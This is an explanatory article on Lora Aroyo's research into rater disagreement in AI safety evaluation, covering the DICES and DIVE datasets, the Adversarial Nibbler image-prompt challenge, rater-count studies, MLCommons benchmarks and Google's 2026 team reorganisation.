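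Unlike CrowdTruth, GRASP uses raters' recorded characteristics, so it can pick out a consistent minority whose members share one. It would miss people who share a political outlook but differ in race, age and gender. Some minority views may also be lost before the analysis starts, because Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign of an unreliable rater. They checked each suspected rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone, which reduces this risk but leaves the decision to their judgement.

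### The crowd and the experts

Companies often settle such disagreements by treating expert labels as ground truth. For the 350-conversation set, a trust and safety specialist who writes rating guidelines had also labelled every conversation, and five others had checked the labels. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), which Aroyo also co-authored, tested the practice by comparing these labels with those of the 104 crowd raters.

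The crowd's majority and the experts disagreed on 119 conversations, or 34%. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts had labelled half of the set unsafe, so the crowd's majority rated about 60% of those conversations safe. Reliability between the two groups was only 0.20. It was highest for political affiliation (0.40) and harmful content (0.31), and lowest for breaches of policy (0.13).

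Many of the disagreements over policy probably had little to do with values. In one friendly chat about fireworks on the Fourth of July, the experts marked the chatbot's reply unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Someone who did not know the company's rules would have had little reason to object. In another conversation, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot said it might not be the best one to answer and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts marked this reply unsafe for bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. The question is offensive, but the raters were judging the reply, and some may have thought the chatbot deflected the question well enough.

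Wang and colleagues regarded the two sets of labels as products of different expertise, since the specialists know the policy and crowd raters know from experience what people like them find harmful. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) went further in a shorter version of the study, *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, and proposed treating a range of perspectives as legitimate alternatives to the expert label. This is persuasive for questions about offence but less so for questions about policy, because a company that wants to know whether its chatbot follows a written rule needs raters who have read the rule.

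Outside researchers have used DICES to test whether language models can stand in for human raters. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the 350 conversations with the average human ratings. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. Because the correlation measures agreement with typical opinion, the higher figure does not make GPT-4 a better judge of safety than most people. A model could score well while missing every view that only a minority holds. *SimBench* (2025) includes the larger DICES set in a test of whether models can reproduce how groups of people answer.

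### Signal, noise and the number of raters

Aroyo presented her general position in a keynote at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference. According to the talk's abstract, Google Research's *The Many Faces of Responsible AI* (2023), differences in perspective and ambiguous content make disagreement unavoidable, and researchers should treat it as "signal and not noise". AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) describes how she showed the audience pictures of objects and asked whether each one was a guitar, which was often hard to decide. As in her work on CrowdTruth, she argued that a crowd's answers reveal uncertainty that a single expert's yes or no would hide.

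Taken literally, the slogan is stronger than her own evidence supports. More than half of the repeat raters in the 2023 study contradicted themselves at least ten times, and the DICES team excluded 32 raters for poor work. The DICES paper acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

Figures from the keynote are consistent with this. With all 123 raters, about 20% of the 350 conversations had nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. With 20 to 50 raters the share was between 23% and 35%, and with fewer than 20 it was around 40% or more. Small groups can hide real disagreement, but some of the apparent ambiguity in these smaller groups was probably due to chance, since the conversations were the same each time.

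A later Google study, "Forest vs Tree", examined how many raters a project needs. Korn and Welty (2026) announced it in March 2026 in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They credit the doctoral student Deepak Pandita and Christopher Homan, who had worked on DICES, but not Aroyo. The study's title refers to two ways of spending a budget: collecting a few ratings on each of many items (the forest) or many ratings on each of fewer items (the tree).

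The team built a simulator from several real datasets, including DICES. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. Each simulation compared two AI models known to differ, to test whether there were enough ratings to detect the difference reliably. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten. But when the aim was only to check whether a model matched the majority label, adding items generally helped more than adding raters.

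About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item suits the chosen measure. That total would cover three raters on each of 333 items, or ten raters on each of 100. The result qualifies the case for large groups of raters that Aroyo and Welty had made since 2013, because a developer who needs only the majority label may do better with more items and fewer raters on each.

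Korn and Welty were concerned with how opinions vary, and their announcement gives no minimum number of raters for comparing demographic groups. Such comparisons take many more raters. Ten would be too few to include one person from each of the 12 groups that the DICES team set out to recruit.

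## Google DeepMind: the safety of generated images and her current role

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models. He wrote that the aim was for them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

Pichai did not name Aroyo's team, but it was part of the Responsible AI organisation, so it probably moved at this point. She had changed affiliation by July 2025, when *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2025) listed her at Google DeepMind. Four of her twelve co-authors were at Google Research, including Ding Wang, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, who had worked with her on DICES.

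Their paper introduced DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset that applied the approach of DICES to images. The images came from an earlier public challenge, Adversarial Nibbler, which Aroyo had helped create.

### Adversarial Nibbler

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers can block prompts that openly ask for violent or sexual images, but innocent-looking prompts can also produce harmful images. Adversarial Nibbler, which began in 2023, invited the public to find these innocent-looking prompts. Participants tried them on several image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and marked what was wrong with the results. The first round produced more than 10,000 prompt-image pairs with automatic safety labels, according to Google Research. About 1,500 of them also had detailed human annotations of the harm and the style of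 attack.

Five policy raters, people trained to apply a written safety policy, then judged each pair that a participant had submitted as unsafe. In the figures Rastogi and colleagues give for 5,219 pairs, all five raters agreed with the participant on 2,308 (44%), and none did on 1,768 (34%). Some of those 1,768 were probably weak competition entries. In others, the participant may have seen a harm that the policy did not cover or that the raters did not recognise.

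Aroyo also co-wrote a paper on AART, a 2023 method that automates part of this work. A language model generates test prompts covering the harms, regions and uses that the developer specifies. This helps developers plan coverage, but a public challenge is more likely to reveal problems that nobody thought to specify.

### How DIVE worked

The DIVE team took 1,000 pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. Participants had reported 450 of them for bias, 300 for sexually explicit imagery and 250 for violence. The team aimed for 50 pairs for each combination of harm and topic, such as bias and religion. When more than 50 were available, it preferred those on which the participant and the five policy raters had been most evenly split.

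The team recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories made 30 groups, and the team recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After removing people whose work looked careless, it had 637 raters for its main analysis. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The "East Asian" category included people who had registered as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" category included Southeast Asians.

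Each rater received about 50 pairs. The interface showed the prompt but hid the image, which the rater could choose to see or skip. Raters then scored the image twice on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought others would find it. They also marked the type of harm and could add a comment.

The paper gives two totals for the dataset, 35,164 harm evaluations and 31,980 responses on the 1,000 pairs, and does not explain the difference. The larger total almost certainly includes the attention checks, in which each of the 637 raters judged five harmless pairs. Those checks would add 3,185 ratings, one more than the difference between the totals.

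The smaller total works out to about 32 ratings per pair, from members of 20 to 30 of the groups. Usually only one member of a group such as Gen Z Black women rated a given image, so the data can show how groups differ across many images but not what a group thinks of a particular one.

### Differences between groups

Raters disagreed a great deal, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.24. To compare two groups, the team estimated the chance that a rating from one would be higher than a rating from the other, while controlling for the topic and the raters' other characteristics. In the usual form of this measure, a tie counts as half:

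$$p = P(A>B)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(A=B)$$

A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher scores. For example, if 60% of comparisons between women and men were ties, a value of 0.55 would mean the woman's score was higher in 25% of all comparisons and lower in 15%.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
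| Gen Z (18–27) higher than Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences by gender and ethnicity are modest. On the scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average of 1.20 for harm to themselves and White raters 0.77. The age difference is too small to matter, although the paper reports it as statistically significant. With tens of thousands of ratings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The published description of the test includes no adjustment for each person having supplied about 50 ratings, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

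All three differences shrank when raters estimated harm to others. Raters who were not bothered by an image often recognised that it might bother someone else.

The choice of images may have affected the comparison by ethnicity. Prompts that mentioned an ethnic group or nationality disproportionately referred to Black people, and references to women and girls were nearly twice as common as references to men and boys. Black raters and women may have given higher scores partly because more of the images were about people like them. A set with more images of older or disabled people, whom the prompts rarely mentioned, might have divided the raters differently.

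Rastogi and colleagues also used the group association index to test whether members of a group agreed more with one another than with outsiders. Black Gen Z raters scored 1.38 and Black millennials 1.29, compared with 1.12 for Black raters as a whole. But these were the only two of 31 combinations that remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. They state that groups defined by all three characteristics are more cohesive than broad ones, but the paper's tables cover only single characteristics and pairs. Each of the 30 groups provided only about one rating per image, so the data offers little basis for measuring agreement within them.

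To estimate the practical effect, the team simulated pairs of small panels of the usual size, repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group for the first panel and five from everybody else for the second. It averaged each panel's scores and counted the images that the first would probably flag and the second would pass. Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the corresponding outside panel passed. The make-up of a panel would therefore change few verdicts, but a company that generates millions of images could still miss many that particular groups object to.

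### What raters wrote

*Just a Strange Pic* (2025), a companion paper, examines the 5,372 written comments in the dataset. Raters often explained their scores with moral, emotional or contextual reasons that did not fit the form's categories. Many were more concerned about harm to other people than to themselves. They also objected to distorted pictures and images that did not match the prompt.

These last complaints make the harm scores harder to interpret. If some people rated a badly drawn face as harmful because it was unpleasant to look at, the scores partly measure image quality. The comments cannot show how common this was, because they were optional for most raters and there was at most about one for every six ratings.

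### Comparison with policy raters and classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues then asked whether existing safety checks would have caught the images that DIVE's raters found harmful. The three checks they compared were the majority vote of the five policy raters and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The majority vote flagged 24% of the images as unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%.

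| Type of harm | Images | All three: safe | All three: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 | 16 |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 |

All three checks missed many of the bias images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on sexual and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on sexual ones. One plausible reason is that recognising nudity takes less cultural knowledge than recognising a stereotype. ShieldGemma also missed bias images because its built-in policies cover sexual content, violence and dangerous content, but not bias.

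The result for policy raters is weaker than it looks, because the team had used their votes to choose the images. In the original collection, a majority of the policy raters had called 53% of the pairs unsafe. The team preferred pairs that divided opinion, which reduced this share to 24% in DIVE and cut the share that everyone had called unsafe from 44% to under 6%. DIVE is made up largely of images that policy raters had passed and a member of the public had reported, which makes policy raters look lenient. The selection is a sensible way to study disagreement, but the resulting error rates do not apply to ordinary images.

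The scoring also made the crowd more likely to count an image as harmful. For each rater, the team took the higher of the two harm scores, then used the most common result as the crowd's verdict. A rater who found an image harmless but thought it would offend others therefore counted as finding it harmful. The policy raters had instead judged whether the image was unsafe under a policy.

The team also did not know the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not tell whether policy raters differed from the crowd because of their training or their backgrounds. Black raters were closer to the policy raters on bias than other groups were, so crowd and policy raters did not always diverge.

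### Can a model stand in for a group?

Rastogi and colleagues presented DIVE as a resource for pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems that account for differing human values instead of one averaged view. One possible use is to have a language model predict how different groups would rate new images, since recruiting hundreds of people for every test is expensive.

The team tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model that processes both text and images. They asked the model to score each image, first with no description of a rater and then from the perspective of each of the 30 groups. The team compared the model's scores with those of each group's human members using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.024 without a description and about 0.23 with one. Also giving the model example ratings made almost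 no difference.

Even 0.23 is a weak match, and the improvement may have little to do with demographics. The instructions that described a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the plain version asked for a score from 0 to 4 without explaining the scale. A fairer comparison would explain the scale every time and check whether a model told to answer as a young Black woman matched young Black women better than older White men.

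Other research gives reason to doubt that it would. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict individual ratings on five subjective tasks. The models improved mainly by learning the habits of particular raters, and learned little about any connection between demographics and ratings. DIVE's figures are compatible with this, because a value of 0.57 describes a difference between groups but is a poor guide to what any one member will say.

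Rastogi and colleagues use demographic categories as a stand-in for lived experience and acknowledge that these leave out much that affects a person's judgement. They suggest that later work could use people's descriptions of themselves or profiles of their values. They also note that they tested only a small model and that there is significant room for improvement.

Demographics predict ratings only weakly, which is a much bigger problem for imitating raters than for recruiting them. A company can benefit from including several South Asian raters on a panel without predicting what they will say. It does need to decide what to do when the panel disagrees, and DIVE does not settle that. According to Google Research's *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, the right way to handle different perspectives depends on the context, which current models have no systematic way to recognise.

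### Current role

At Google DeepMind, Aroyo is a senior research scientist and still leads the DEER team. According to Google Research, she has led safety evaluations of several of Gemini's capabilities, including its handling of different kinds of media. Her profile gives no details of the methods, so it is unclear how much the evaluations use large and varied groups of raters like DIVE's.

She has also continued to argue publicly against relying on a single correct label. Briefly's *Embracing Pluralism*, a summary of an article about her work, describes her case against the "gold standard" answer in AI evaluation. The article connects the problem to the field's earlier emphasis on data quantity, which produced large datasets that drew on a narrow range of people. DIVE supports her position most strongly on bias, where people's backgrounds and knowledge affect what they notice.

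Outside Google, Aroyo works with MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. She was a founding member of its AI safety working group, which published the first version of a safety benchmark, v0.5, in 2024. It contained 43,090 test prompts generated from templates and covered seven of the 13 types of hazard the group had defined. The prompts represented ordinary, malicious and vulnerable adult users chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The group tried the benchmark on more than a dozen models but warned against using this version to judge whether a system was safe.

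MLCommons released version 1.0 of its safety benchmark in December 2024 under the name AILuminate. It covers 12 types of hazard in text conversations and grades systems on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Aroyo co-leads a separate group on multimodal safety, which covers systems that handle images or other media as well as text. A shared benchmark needs a consistent way to decide whether each answer is acceptable, so this work also has to deal with disagreement among raters.

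### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

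According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of the *Journal*'s report, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, some members of the responsibility team told managers that the change would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Their concern about access is similar to the reason Pichai gave in 2024 for moving responsibility teams into DeepMind.

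Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president in charge of the team, said its work would not change and it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind (Darth Sahara, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 2026).

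None of these reports mentions Aroyo or her team. Her Google Research profile still listed her at DeepMind in October 2026, but it is undated and may not reflect recent changes. Public sources therefore do not establish whether the reorganisation affected her team.
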